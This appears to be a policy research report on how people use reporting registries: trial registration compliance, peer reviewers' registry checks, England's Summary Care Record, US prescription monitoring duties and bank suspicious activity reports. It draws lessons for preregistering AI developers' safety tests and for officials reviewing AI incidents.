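*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) is the main study of whether sponsors complied. The three Oxford researchers downloaded the whole registry in September 2019, when it held 316,342 trials. They used software to apply the regulation's criteria to each entry and removed trials with an official extension, which left 4,209 whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and at any point for 2,686 (63.8%). The other 1,523 had none. The share posted on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

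After adjustment for other differences between trials, commercial sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and internal procedures help, and a survey of academic organisations published in 2018 supports this. Only 35% of those organisations had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025).

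Poor administration is a weaker explanation for some of the missing commercial results. Once a trial was overdue, a company was less likely than a university or hospital to report the results at all. Some companies may have abandoned the product or gone out of business, and others may have preferred not to disclose a bad result.

The latest official figure is from April 2026, when the FDA said that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. About 70% had therefore reported, compared with 63.8% in 2019. The real improvement may be smaller, because by 2026 sponsors had had much longer to file late, and the FDA's method differed from that of DeVito and colleagues. The FDA also did not say how many results arrived on time. For trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the share was about half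 between 2019 and 2022, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026).

### Reminders, notices and fines

The FDA can send a sponsor a preliminary notice and then a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. After that it can impose a fine of up to $15,107 a day, according to *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year beyond the 30 days could owe about $5.5 million. NIH can also withhold grants.

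| Step | How often the FDA has taken it |
|---|---|
| Reminder message | More than 2,200 companies and researchers, on 30 March 2026 |
| Preliminary notice | 232 in the 13 years to April 2026 |
| Notice of Noncompliance | 10 from 2021 to October 2026 |
| Fine | None on record |

The FDA has sent about 18 preliminary notices a year, based on the total in Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*, although DeVito and colleagues had counted 2,487 trials in breach of the law by September 2019. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices, with no penalty against any of them. The agency sent two more in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Neither appears to have led to a fine.

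DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, and argued that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines. The FDA had told them in 2018 that it aimed for "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action". Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, later petitioned the FDA to impose fines and publish its preliminary notices. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

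The FDA's best argument is that its letters work, but that is also a reason to send more of them. Califf and colleagues call the letters "very effective" for the trials that receive them, and UAEM agrees that formal notices usually bring in the missing results. Califf and colleagues explain that the FDA must first gather evidence that the law covers a trial, sometimes from confidential files, and that it has other trial rules to enforce. These are real constraints, but DeVito and colleagues used software and public data to identify thousands of apparently overdue trials. The reminders of March 2026 suggest that the FDA can also contact many sponsors at once, although it has not yet said how many responded.

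Pressure from outsiders has had modest results so far. Oxford's Bennett Institute still runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names each overdue trial and its sponsor. UAEM used it to pick 39 sponsors with poor records and wrote to them. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), though some sponsors improved a lot and others got worse. There was no comparison group, so the letters may not have caused the rise.

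Auditors and journalists used the UK's register of algorithms in a similar way, mostly to count missing records. Comparing a trial's registered goals with its paper takes more work, and for most trials the natural time to do it is before a journal accepts the paper.

### What peer reviewers did with the registry

Before publishing a trial, a journal sends the manuscript to peer reviewers, outside experts who advise the editor on whether to accept it. In spring 2012, Mathieu and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,033 people. About half had recently published a trial, and the others had reviewed for one of three journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The survey received 1,136 usable responses (37.5%), 676 of them from people who had reviewed a trial manuscript in the previous two years.

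Of the 676 peer reviewers, 232 (34.3%) had looked at the trial's registry entry, and nearly all of those checked the primary outcome. When the entry and the manuscript differed, 206 of the 232 (88.8%) mentioned it in their comments to the journal, 46 (19.8%) advised the editor not to accept the paper, and eight did nothing.

These figures probably overstate how often reviewers check the registry. People interested in registration were more likely to answer, and reviewers for the three journals may know more about it than most. The percentages for discrepancies are shares of all 232 people who looked, which would mean that every one of them had found a discrepancy, so some respondents were probably describing what they would do. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that most reviewers did not open the registry, but weaker evidence of how those who opened it reacted.

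The 386 reviewers who had not looked could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not looking | Reviewers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The manuscript had no registration number | 132 | 34% |
| Lack of time | 128 | 33% |
| The registered information was not useful | 100 | 26% |
| Did not know the information was available | 54 | 14% |
| The process was too complicated | 39 | 10% |
| The trial had no registry entry | 34 | 9% |
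| Forgot | 26 | 7% |
| Thought the journal had already checked | 13 | 3% |

The most common reason, a missing registration number, is surprising seven years after the journals' rule, since the number is the easiest thing for an editor to demand. Some of the manuscripts may have gone to journals that did not follow the rule. The complaint that entries were not useful also has some basis. Mathieu and colleagues cite a study of 2,178 trials with results in the registry, which found that 20% listed more than two primary outcomes. When researchers register several primary outcomes, a reviewer cannot easily show that they changed their goal.

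Most reviewers also thought checking was an editor's job. About three-quarters said one of the journal's editors should make sure that a trial was registered, and 7.4% said the reviewer should. They were divided over who should compare the registry entry with the manuscript, with 31.1% choosing the academic editor, 26.2% the managing editor and 25.1% the reviewer. Editors and reviewers could each reasonably assume that the other had made the comparison.

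Trial registration spread because editors could refuse a paper over a missing registration number, which takes a minute to check. Nobody refused a paper for lack of a comparison with its registry entry, which took longer and required judgment about whether a difference mattered. Reviewers with a complete, well-written manuscript could finish their reports without opening anything else.

### Giving reviewers the entry

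The reviewers who thought checking was their job said a direct link to the registry entry would help most. If they were right, the obstacle was mainly infrastructure, and journals could easily remove it.

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*. They gave reviewers information from the registry entry for the trial under review, then measured how often the outcomes in the published papers agreed with the registered ones. The experiment ran at 13 leading medical journals from November 2018 to October 2019. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the groups start without the new practice and switch to it at different times in random order.

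Agreement was 6 percentage points lower when reviewers had the information, with a 90% confidence interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. The result is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain, but it does not support the idea that reviewers only needed easier access.

The experiment measured the published papers, so it cannot show where the process failed. Reviewers may have ignored the information, or they may have reported discrepancies that the editor or the researchers did not act on. The second explanation would fit the survey, where far more reviewers mentioned discrepancies than advised against acceptance. In that case, reviewers would have consulted the record without changing the decision. Requiring editors to resolve each discrepancy before acceptance might fix that problem, but a better link would not.

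Registry results still often differed from published results about a decade after the 2007 law. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined large late-stage trials that high-impact journals had published between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result in the registry differed from the paper. The figure includes differences of any size, so it overstates the share of misleading papers.

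Some journals now use a format called registered reports. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal accepts the paper in principle whatever the result, so researchers have much less reason to hide a disappointing one. Reviewers are later responsible for checking the finished paper against the plan.

Researchers who combine all the trials of a treatment need the registry more than peer reviewers do, because a peer reviewer already has a manuscript that seems to contain everything. Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that about half of the trials with results in the registry had no published results. Researchers who read only journals would miss those results, for which the registry may be the only source.

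### Tests that developers run on their own models

An AI developer testing its own model is much like a drug company trialling its own drug. Both choose the test, hold the data and profit from a good result. In the Lancet study, companies filed more reliably than universities or the government, which suggests that this conflict of interest does not necessarily lead to poor filing. Frontier developers are large and well staffed, so they could probably meet a fixed deadline if someone enforced it.

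Registration in advance is the part of the system that would transfer best to AI. A developer could record that it will test a named version of a model, with safeguards off, for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and state which score would count as dangerous. If no result arrived by the due date, an official would notice. If the developer raised that threshold from 50% to 70% after the model had scored 60%, the official could see that too. A report written only after testing does not protect against missing results or changed thresholds.

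But AI has no equivalent of the journals. A frontier developer can publish its results on its own website the day it releases a model, without an editor's permission. Some other body would need the power to withhold something the developer wants, such as a government contract or access to a market. The EU's AI Office, which already receives model reports from companies that signed the Code of Practice, could ask for test plans as well, but it cannot reject a model the way an editor rejects a paper.

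Secret tests are also easier to run on a model than on patients. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and sometimes hundreds of participants, any of whom might ask what happened to the results. A developer can test a model privately over a weekend, then register a test it knows the model will pass. Registration would catch this only if the developer had to keep logs of earlier runs and someone could inspect them.

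Trial registries are also designed for treatments and plans that stay mostly fixed for months or years. Developers test many versions of a model during training and often change the test as they learn how to get better performance from the model. Some of these changes improve the test, so a rule that treated every change as suspicious would discourage careful testing. A workable registry would probably cover only the few tests that determine whether a developer releases a model or adds safeguards, and would let developers amend a plan if they gave the date and reason. Part of the plan might have to stay confidential, because publishing a detailed test for weapons knowledge could be dangerous.

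Someone would still have to compare the plan with the result. AI officials might do this more reliably than peer reviewers if they were paid to do it and had few models to cover. But an official given a polished report by the developer could neglect the plan for the same reasons reviewers did, unless the law required a written comparison as part of the decision.

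## Shared patient records and prescription databases

Unlike peer reviewers, doctors in some US states have a legal duty to consult records. Before prescribing an opioid, a strong and addictive type of painkiller, they must check a state database of the drugs that pharmacies have already dispensed to the patient. Most of these states had the database before they added the duty, so researchers could see what the duty changed. England's health service built a national summary of patients' records but let doctors and nurses decide when to open it, and for years they seldom did.

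### England's Summary Care Record

The Summary Care Record is a short extract from the file that a patient's general practitioner (GP) keeps. At first it listed only medicines, allergies and bad reactions to drugs. It was meant for clinicians who did not know the patient, such as a doctor covering a weekend shift or the staff of an emergency department. The National Health Service (NHS) began creating the records in 2007 and had created 1.5 million by early 2010.

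*Adoption and non-adoption of a shared electronic summary record in England* (Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues, 2010) evaluated the scheme for the Department of Health. It drew on computer logs of 416,325 consultations at out-of-hours services and walk-in centres in three areas between August 2008 and January 2010, along with 214 observed consultations and 140 interviews. Clinicians opened a record in 4% of all consultations and in 21% of those where the patient had one, which implies that the patient had a record in about 19% of consultations. These figures come from logs, so they are more reliable than the peer-reviewer survey, which relied on reviewers' own accounts of what they had done.

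Clinicians varied widely around the average. Among the 348 who had seen at least ten patients with a record, some opened none and one opened 84%. *Expert view* (Byrne, 2010), whose author worked on the study, reports that 17% of clinicians never opened an available record. In the area with the longest steady use, the clinician's identity predicted whether a record would be opened better than any other factor the researchers measured, though it explained only about 15% of the variation. Doctors were no more likely than nurses to look. Clinicians who saw more patients looked more often, as one would expect if checking becomes a habit with practice.

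The interviews and observations suggested several reasons why clinicians did not look at records. Many patients had no record. Two of the areas had joined the scheme early, but 56% of GP practices in one and 24% in the other were still not uploading anything by 2010. Some had software that could not do it, and some objected on ethical grounds. Low coverage also led some clinicians to stop looking for the records that did exist.

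Logging in was another obstacle. A clinician needed a smart card, a password and a computer with a card reader. People lost their cards, forgot their passwords or had trained so long ago that they had forgotten what to do. In one emergency department, about 20 clinicians shared three terminals. Hospital staff usually had to switch programs. They opened fewer than 30 records a week across the three areas.

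But the login cannot be the main reason records went unopened in the out-of-hours centres, where the software let clinicians open a record with one click. Clinicians there and in the walk-in centres still left about four in five available records unopened.

Clinicians often had no need to look, because the patient had a minor illness, wanted a certificate, knew which medicines they took or had brought them along. A GP's letter or an ambulance crew sometimes supplied the same facts. The 21% therefore does not measure failure, since nobody knows how many of the other consultations would have gone better with the record. Clinicians did look more often for conditions such as urinary infections, where recent drugs and allergies matter. But the differences between illnesses were much smaller than the differences between clinicians, so need explains only part of the pattern.

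Some clinicians also avoided the record because they were afraid of setting off the system's alerts about possible unauthorised access.

When clinicians did open a record, it sometimes changed what they did. In one case, a patient phoned an out-of-hours centre with what seemed a trivial request. The nurse opened the record, saw 12 current medicines, some for serious illnesses, and moved the patient up the list for a call back. Greenhalgh and colleagues saw no case in which a record clearly prevented harm, but medication errors are rare enough that this benefit could easily have failed to show up in 214 consultations. They also found records that were out of date or wrong. One listed a childhood reaction to penicillin, though the patient had probably never been given penicillin as a child. Clinicians coped by checking records with patients and against other documents.

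### Use after nearly everyone had a record

The NHS went on to create records for almost the whole population, which allows a rough test of how much coverage alone achieves.

| Date | Records | Views per week | Weekly views per million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2013 | 13.5 million | 1,800 | 133 |
| July 2014 | 40 million | 19,000 | 475 |
| December 2017 | About 53 million | About 151,000 | About 2,850 |

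The first row is an estimate by the doctors' magazine Pulse that clinicians were viewing records for about 0.5% of out-of-hours calls in the areas concerned. The second comes from Digital Health News' *SCR reaches 40m patients* (2014), which also reports that some people had wanted to scrap the scheme after figures showed only 240,000 views in total by February 2013. The last row converts a claim in Wired-Gov's *Boost to patient records cuts burden on NHS* that a professional opened a record every four seconds, at a time when 96% of people had one.

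Between 2014 and 2017 the number of records grew by about a third while weekly views grew eightfold, so most of the later growth in views must have had other causes. More kinds of staff gained access, including pharmacists, and more hospitals connected their own systems. At Hull and East Yorkshire Hospitals, weekly use rose from about 500 to 2,500 after the trust introduced electronic patient records, according to Management in Practice. A clinical director there put this down largely to ease of use. There was no comparison group, but nearly every patient already had a record, so the rise is hard to attribute to more patients having records.

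Scottish clinicians used a similar record much more. The Emergency Care Summary had about 230,000 views a month for 5.1 million people, according to *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review of 22 studies. That is about 45 monthly views per 1,000 people, compared with about 12 in England in 2017.

Pharmacists are the clearest example of habit keeping people from checking shared records. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Why are few pharmacies using the summary care record?* found in 2018 that more than 85% of community pharmacies opened no records in a typical week, although nearly every patient had one. Nine pharmacies opened more than 100 each. Mohammed Hussain of NHS Digital, which ran the system, wanted pharmacists to check the record before phoning the GP, but in a survey by their professional body, 41% said they would still contact a GP instead.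 Some of this low use was reasonable, since many pharmacies have their own records of regular customers and the national record left out test results and most diagnoses.

In 2020 pharmacists opened the summary care record 1,088,459 times, 30% more than the year before but only once for every 945 items they dispensed (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Summary care record views in community pharmacy increased by 30% in 2020*). The ratio overstates how much pharmacists neglected the record, because most items are probably repeat prescriptions for known customers. Covid may explain part of the rise, because during the pandemic the record began to show which patients qualified for free home delivery.

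Newer systems that share more of the GP's file have been used much more. GP Connect had registered 580 million record views by April 2025, according to NHS Digital's *Deployment and utilisation*, and OneLondon's *2025 Highlights Report* (2025) counts over 29 million views of London's shared record in 2025, or about three per resident. Neither figure comes with a count of the consultations in which a clinician could have looked, but both suggest that the early indifference was partly because the record contained very little.

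### American databases that doctors could ignore

Prescription drug monitoring programs are state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. A doctor can use one to see whether a patient asking for opioids recently got them from several other doctors, a practice known as doctor shopping. The earliest programs served the police and used carbon copies of prescriptions. Even after the databases moved online, some states barred doctors from searching them or let them look up only existing patients.

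Few doctors used early prescription databases when given access, as Buchmueller and Carey (2018) note in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*. The 2017 working-paper version gives examples. In Florida, which had a notorious opioid problem, fewer than one in ten physicians had created a login a year after the database opened. Two years after Rhode Island gave prescribers access, officials estimated that they used the database for only 10% of prescriptions. Doctors complained about paperwork and interference with clinical practice, and said that a list of prescriptions was hard to interpret without context. Some states protected prescribers from prosecution for not checking the database.

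New York made checking its prescription database compulsory in 2013. Registrations increased fourteenfold, and daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. Kentucky, Tennessee and Ohio also saw very large increases after they made checking compulsory.

### The comparison between states

More searches do not necessarily change decisions. Buchmueller and Carey measured the effect on prescriptions using insurance claims from 2007 to 2013 for a random 5% of people in Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled Americans. The data covered about 950,000 people in each half-year. Ten states introduced a duty to check in that period, nine of which already had a database. Seventeen others introduced a database without a duty.

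The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that adopted a policy with the change elsewhere over the same period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers rose from 2.0% to 2.4% in states without a duty, and from 2.2% to 2.4% in states that introduced one. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points less in the states that introduced a duty, so the estimated effect of the duty is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. National trends and permanent differences between states cancel out.

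Buchmueller and Carey found no sign that prescription databases reduced misuse in states that introduced only a database, but they found very different results in states that also imposed a duty to check it.

| Outcome among opioid users, per half-year | Estimated effect of a duty to check |
|---|---|
| Opioids from five or more pharmacies | 16% lower |
| Four or more visits as a new patient | 14% lower |
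| Opioids from five or more prescribers | 8% lower |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | 6% lower |
| More than seven months' supply | 5% lower, on weaker evidence |
| Very high average daily dose | No change |
| Opioid poisoning | No statistically clear change |

The percentages apply to small groups. Only 2.3% of opioid users had five or more prescribers in a half-year, so an 8% fall means about two fewer such patients per 1,000 users. But the databases were designed to find these patients, and the effects were larger among people with a history of doctor shopping.

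Five states required a check for nearly every opioid prescription. Three required one only if the prescriber was suspicious, which meant the prescriber had to become suspicious without the database's help. Two required one only in particular settings or for one drug. The broad laws reduced excessive quantities most, though even the limited ones reduced doctor shopping. Ukert and Polsky (2023) studied working-age people with commercial insurance after emergency department visits and found that only the broadest laws reduced prescribing.

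The design assumes that states with a duty would otherwise have had the same trends as the rest. Buchmueller and Carey tested this. The two groups had mostly similar trends beforehand, though pharmacy shopping may have started to fall early, perhaps because doctors were preparing for the new rules. Removing any one state hardly changed the results. The duty had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, so the results did not reflect a general change in prescribing. Some states made other reforms at the same time, such as letting assistants search on a doctor's behalf, but those reforms did not produce the same results in states without a duty.

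This is good evidence that the duty changed prescribing for Medicare patients. The evidence about harm is weaker, because poisonings did not clearly fall and the claims do not include drugs bought for cash or on the street. The study also cannot show how the duty worked, because the claims do not record which doctors searched or what they saw.

### Information or inconvenience

A duty to check a prescription database could reduce opioid prescribing because doctors learn something about the patient, or because the inconvenience of the search deters them from prescribing. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, used Kentucky's law, in force since July 2012, to separate the two effects. Prescribing fell broadly, including among patients who had not been taking opioids. A search on those patients would usually find nothing alarming, so inconvenience is the more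 likely reason.

In the earlier working paper, Alpert and colleagues attributed most of the decline to inconvenience, though information clearly mattered too. They also found that the inconvenience did not deter physicians from prescribing to the patients who would benefit most. If they are right, a registry can change decisions even when its contents do not, so a fall in risky decisions after a duty takes effect does not prove that anyone learned much from the records.

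Their result also presents regulators with a trade-off. Making the search quicker should lead more doctors to do it, but could weaken any part of the effect that came from the inconvenience of searching.

### Letters and emails in Minnesota

Clinicians do not always check prescription databases when the law requires it. Minnesota has required prescribers to have a database account since 2017 and to search the database before most opioid prescriptions since 2021. Yet clinicians who did not search wrote 32% of the state's opioid prescriptions in 2023 (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025, *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*).

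Sacarny's team ran two randomised trials of reminders with the state. The first, published in 2023, involved 12,000 prescribers who had combined opioids with other drugs that raise the risk of overdose. In spring 2021 the researchers sent some of them a letter about the new duty, some a letter listing their own patients on risky combinations, some a letter with both, and the rest nothing. According to Minnesota Management and Budget's *Encouraging Prescription Monitoring Program (PMP) Engagement*, the letter about the duty raised the search rate by 4.5 percentage points and the combined letter raised it by 4.0. The letter that only listed patients had no effect on searching.

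Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Randomized Trial Shows Simple Letters Promote Better-Informed Opioid Prescribing* reports a 9% increase in the share of prescribers searching the database, lasting at least eight months. Because the rise was 4.5 percentage points, the 9% figure implies that about half the prescribers were already searching without a letter. None of the letters detectably changed prescribing.

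The second trial, in 2024, targeted 7,872 physicians and physician assistants who were not following the rules. Some had no account or an inactive one, and others rarely or never searched. One group received emails about the legal requirement, another received emails about the clinical benefits, and a third received none. The emails asked each clinician to fix their specific problem, for example by creating an account.

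| Over 60 days | Did what the email asked | Searched at least once | Average searches per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email | 11.8% | 14.6% | 0.9 |
| Email on clinical benefits | 25.9% | About 20% | About 1.2 |
| Email on the legal requirement | 38.3% | About 24% | About 1.5 |

The legal message worked about twice as well as the clinical one. Sacarny and colleagues suggest that some clinicians had not known about the duty and that others may have taken the email as a sign of enforcement. The first column overstates the emails' effect, because more than half the clinicians were asked to open an account. About three-quarters of those who received the legal email did not search during the 60 days, although some may not have prescribed an opioid in that time.

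Neither email changed prescribing. This seems to contradict Buchmueller and Carey, but they studied different people in a different period. By 2024 doctors were already prescribing opioids more cautiously, and most clinicians in the trial prescribed few risky ones. They were also the last to adopt the database, so they may have been the least inclined to act on it. The emails also led to only about one extra search for every two clinicians.

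### The database inside the patient's file

Before 2020, most clinicians at M Health Fairview, a Minnesota health system, had to leave the patient's file and log in to a separate website to search the state prescription database. In *Effect of Integrating Access to a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, Neprash, Vock and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about half of 43 primary care clinics to receive a tool that opened the database from within the file. The tool also displayed an alert if the patient had recently received several opioid prescriptions.

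Among the 309 clinicians who shared their search counts with the researchers, those with the tool went from an average of 8.8 searches a month to 14.8, while those without it went from 6.6 to 6.9. Relative to each group's starting rate, clinicians with the tool searched 60% more than those using the ordinary website. The committee monitoring the trial recommended giving the tool to every clinic early, and the health system did so in March 2021.

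The effect was larger among clinicians with fewer years in practice. This supports the idea that habit matters, although newer clinicians may learn new software faster. The trial cannot separate the effect of the shorter route from that of the alert, because clinics received both at once. It also did not measure prescribing.

Minnesota's duty to search took effect in January 2021, about four months into the trial, so the researchers could compare the duty and the tool in the same clinics. Searches rose that month in clinics with and without the tool, but by much less than the tool had raised them. The increase seemed larger in clinics with the tool, so the duty and the tool may reinforce each other. New York's hundredfold rise shows that a duty can increase searches far more, but prescribers there had almost never searched before, and Minnesota had done little to publicise its duty.

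### What each remedy achieved

The evidence comes from different countries, years and groups of clinicians, so the effects below can't be ranked precisely or added together.

| Remedy | Effect on consulting | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | Up to a fivefold rise in England's early sites, if clinicians had kept opening 21% of available records | Occasional changes in care, with no direct evidence of better safety |
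| Fewer steps, plus an alert | 60% more searches than in comparison clinics | Not measured |
| Duty to consult | From under 400 to over 40,000 daily searches in New York | Less doctor and pharmacy shopping |
| Reminders | An extra 4 to 10 clinicians in every 100 searched | None detected |

Nobody can consult a record that does not exist, so coverage limits use, but use in English pharmacies has been far below that limit. Reducing the steps needed to open a record helps people who already have some reason to look. Reminders worked best when they mentioned a legal duty, so a regulator should expect less from reminders that don't. Only the legal duty has good evidence of changing decisions, and some of that change came from the inconvenience of checking.

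Neprash and colleagues cite a study of one state in which prescribers searched the database for only 52% of the opioid prescriptions for which the law required a search. They blame prescribers' resentment of legislators' interference as well as slow, separate software.

### Costs and objections

Clinicians' most concrete objection is the time these systems take. *Physician perspective on the implementation of risk mitigation strategies* reports that physicians gave time as a reason for not checking the databases, even though they supported them in principle. In England, the median consultation lasted ten minutes when the clinician opened the shared record and nine when they didn't. Complex patients probably account for some of that difference, but the designers had hoped the record would shorten consultations. Sacarny and colleagues acknowledge that their emails may have taken up clinicians'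 time without improving anyone's prescriptions, but point out that clinicians with an account are better prepared for the next risky patient.

A duty to search can also produce cursory checks. The database logs only that someone opened a patient's history, so a hurried doctor can comply without reading it. None of the studies measured how often this happens. A quicker tool might make it more common, because a 60% increase in searches need not bring an equal increase in attention. Requiring a written reason for each decision would better test whether doctors had read the history, but it would take more time.

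The most serious objection to compulsory checks is that they might harm patients. Doctors could refuse opioids to people in real pain, or patients cut off by one doctor could turn to street drugs. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, from the Reason Foundation, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that the programs fail to reduce overdoses and push people towards the black market. Buchmueller and Carey found some evidence that patients avoided the checks by seeing prescribers in other states. Their poisoning results also give critics some support, although another study they cite linked compulsory checks to fewer overdose deaths. The evidence on patients in pain is more reassuring. Compulsory checks did not reduce high-quantity prescriptions for people with cancer, and in Kentucky the inconvenience of checking did not deter doctors from treating those who would benefit most.

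Privacy was a larger issue in England. Fewer than 1% of patients opted out of the Summary Care Record, but critics doubted that the rest had understood the letter telling them about it. From late 2008 clinicians had to ask permission before opening a record, which protected patients but added a step. In the 2010 study, a hospital pharmacist decided not to open the record of a confused patient who spoke little English because the patient might not have understood the request, even though the record was designed for such cases.

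### A similar duty for AI officials

A doctor can look up a patient's history in the database by name and date of birth. But an official deciding whether an AI developer's explanation of a failure is adequate would often need to find similar failures at other companies, described in different words. A duty to search would be of little use until the records had common categories for causes and types of failure. The search would also have to be part of the official's case-handling software.

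In other respects the duty would be easier to apply to officials than to doctors. Officials make far fewer decisions, so an extra hour per case would add little work overall, and a written comparison with earlier incidents would be much harder to fake than a click. But if the duty applied only when an official opened an investigation, it could discourage investigations, because officials could avoid the extra work by doing nothing. It would be safer to require the search as soon as an incident report arrives, whatever the official then decides.

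## Suspicious activity reports and the investigators who search them

New York's doctors seldom searched the prescription database until the law required it. Most US federal investigators use the reports that banks file on suspicious customers, though they have no comparable legal duty to do so. As in AI incident reporting, private firms file the reports and government officials are meant to use them.

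Suspicious activity reports (SARs) go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that administers the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other firms must report most cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN. They must also file a SAR when a transaction looks criminal, which, unlike the cash reports, requires judgment.

### What a bank must report

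GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) explains that a bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or "has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. A bank that overlooks obvious signs therefore still breaks the rule. Banks must file even if nobody was harmed, whereas California's SB 53 usually requires an injury or worse before an incident must be reported.

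Federal regulations give a bank 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report includes a written account of who did what, where, when and why. The bank must give its supporting documents to law enforcement on request, without a subpoena.

The law forbids banks to tell the customer, or almost anyone else, that a SAR exists. This secrecy protects investigations and innocent customers, but it also hides how useful the reports are. A prosecutor may receive a suspect's account records without learning that a SAR led investigators to them.

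### Protection for filers and penalties for silence

A customer whose bank reports them might sue for defamation or breach of privacy, so since 1992 the Act has protected banks from such claims. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank needs a good-faith suspicion to qualify. *Lopez v. First Union* (1997) held that it does, while *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) found no such condition in the statute. The protection is strong on either reading, and customers rarely learn that a report exists. But banks can still be penalised for filing late or not at all, so the protection is narrower than the safe harbour that GovAI proposes for AI developers.

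FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three civil penalties totalling more than $1.3 billion, nearly all of it from TD Bank. Each year from 2015 to 2018, bank examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, though few of these violations concerned serious weaknesses.

A bank can be penalized for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but not for filing a useless report. Suppose, using invented figures, that filing on a doubtful transaction costs a bank $100 more than closing the case, while not filing carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million penalty. Not filing then has an expected cost of $500, so the bank has a financial reason to file even if it thinks the customer is almost certainly innocent.

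Banks call this defensive filing, and its extent is hard to measure. In 2018 banks filed more than 44,000 SARs on amounts below the $5,000 threshold, about 5% of their total. Industry associations told GAO that banks do this partly because filing carries no risk. But some of these reports may be valuable, since investigators said the type of activity can matter more than the amount, as in human trafficking cases.

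Banks also get little information that would help them file more selectively. GAO's 2019 report *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the Treasury and some agencies counted the reports that produced investigations but did not consistently share the figures. In 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO found that most agencies still did not collect such data, so FinCEN could not tell banks which reports had helped.

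### Who uses the reports

For its 2020 audit, GAO surveyed a random sample of 5,257 of the roughly 42,000 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. The survey ran from November 2019 to March 2020 and asked about their work from 2015 to 2018. About 57% responded.

| Stage of a case | Share of staff working at that stage who used the reports |
|---|---|
| Starting an investigation | 59% |
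| Conducting an investigation | 72% |
| Prosecuting after charges | 44% |

The survey is better evidence than the peer reviewers' answers about trial registries, because GAO sampled at random and adjusted for differences in who replied. People who use the reports may still have been more likely to respond. The response rate was 76% at the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the heaviest user of the reports, and 45% at the Secret Service.

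The survey did not ask people why they had not used the reports, so the explanations come from GAO and agency officials. Some staff work on violent crime or immigration, where money matters less. Others may have used the reports without knowing it, since FBI analysts search them centrally and pass on the results.

The form also made it harder to search for some crimes. Among staff who worked on fraud, 89% used the reports for that work, compared with only 27% of those who worked on human trafficking. Until 2018 the form had no separate category for trafficking, so investigators looking for new cases had to guess which words banks had used.

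Most users had a practical reason to search, since at least 74% said they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one. Without a SAR, an investigator may have to find a suspect's bank through surveillance or informants, then ask a prosecutor for a subpoena, and repeat the process for each new account. That can take weeks or months. The reports can also save work by ending a line of inquiry, and 61% of those who used them in investigations at least occasionally found one that helped to rule out a subject or narrow a case.

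### Four ways of reaching the reports

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2009) reports that 16 of 20 law enforcement agencies considered direct access to the database FinCEN's most valuable service. An agency with direct access signs an agreement with FinCEN, and its approved staff then search the database through a web portal. Some federal agencies also download the data into their own systems and can match it automatically against their files. The FBI runs a monthly search for reports related to open cases and emails the results to the agents in charge.

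Review teams of federal, state and local investigators cover all 94 federal judicial districts. They meet monthly, according to the IRS, to go through new SARs from their area and choose cases to pursue. FinCEN also trained 15,300 users in fiscal 2025, up from about 5,600 in 2018.

The survey shows how staff at each agency found reports. The last three columns cover only people who used the reports.

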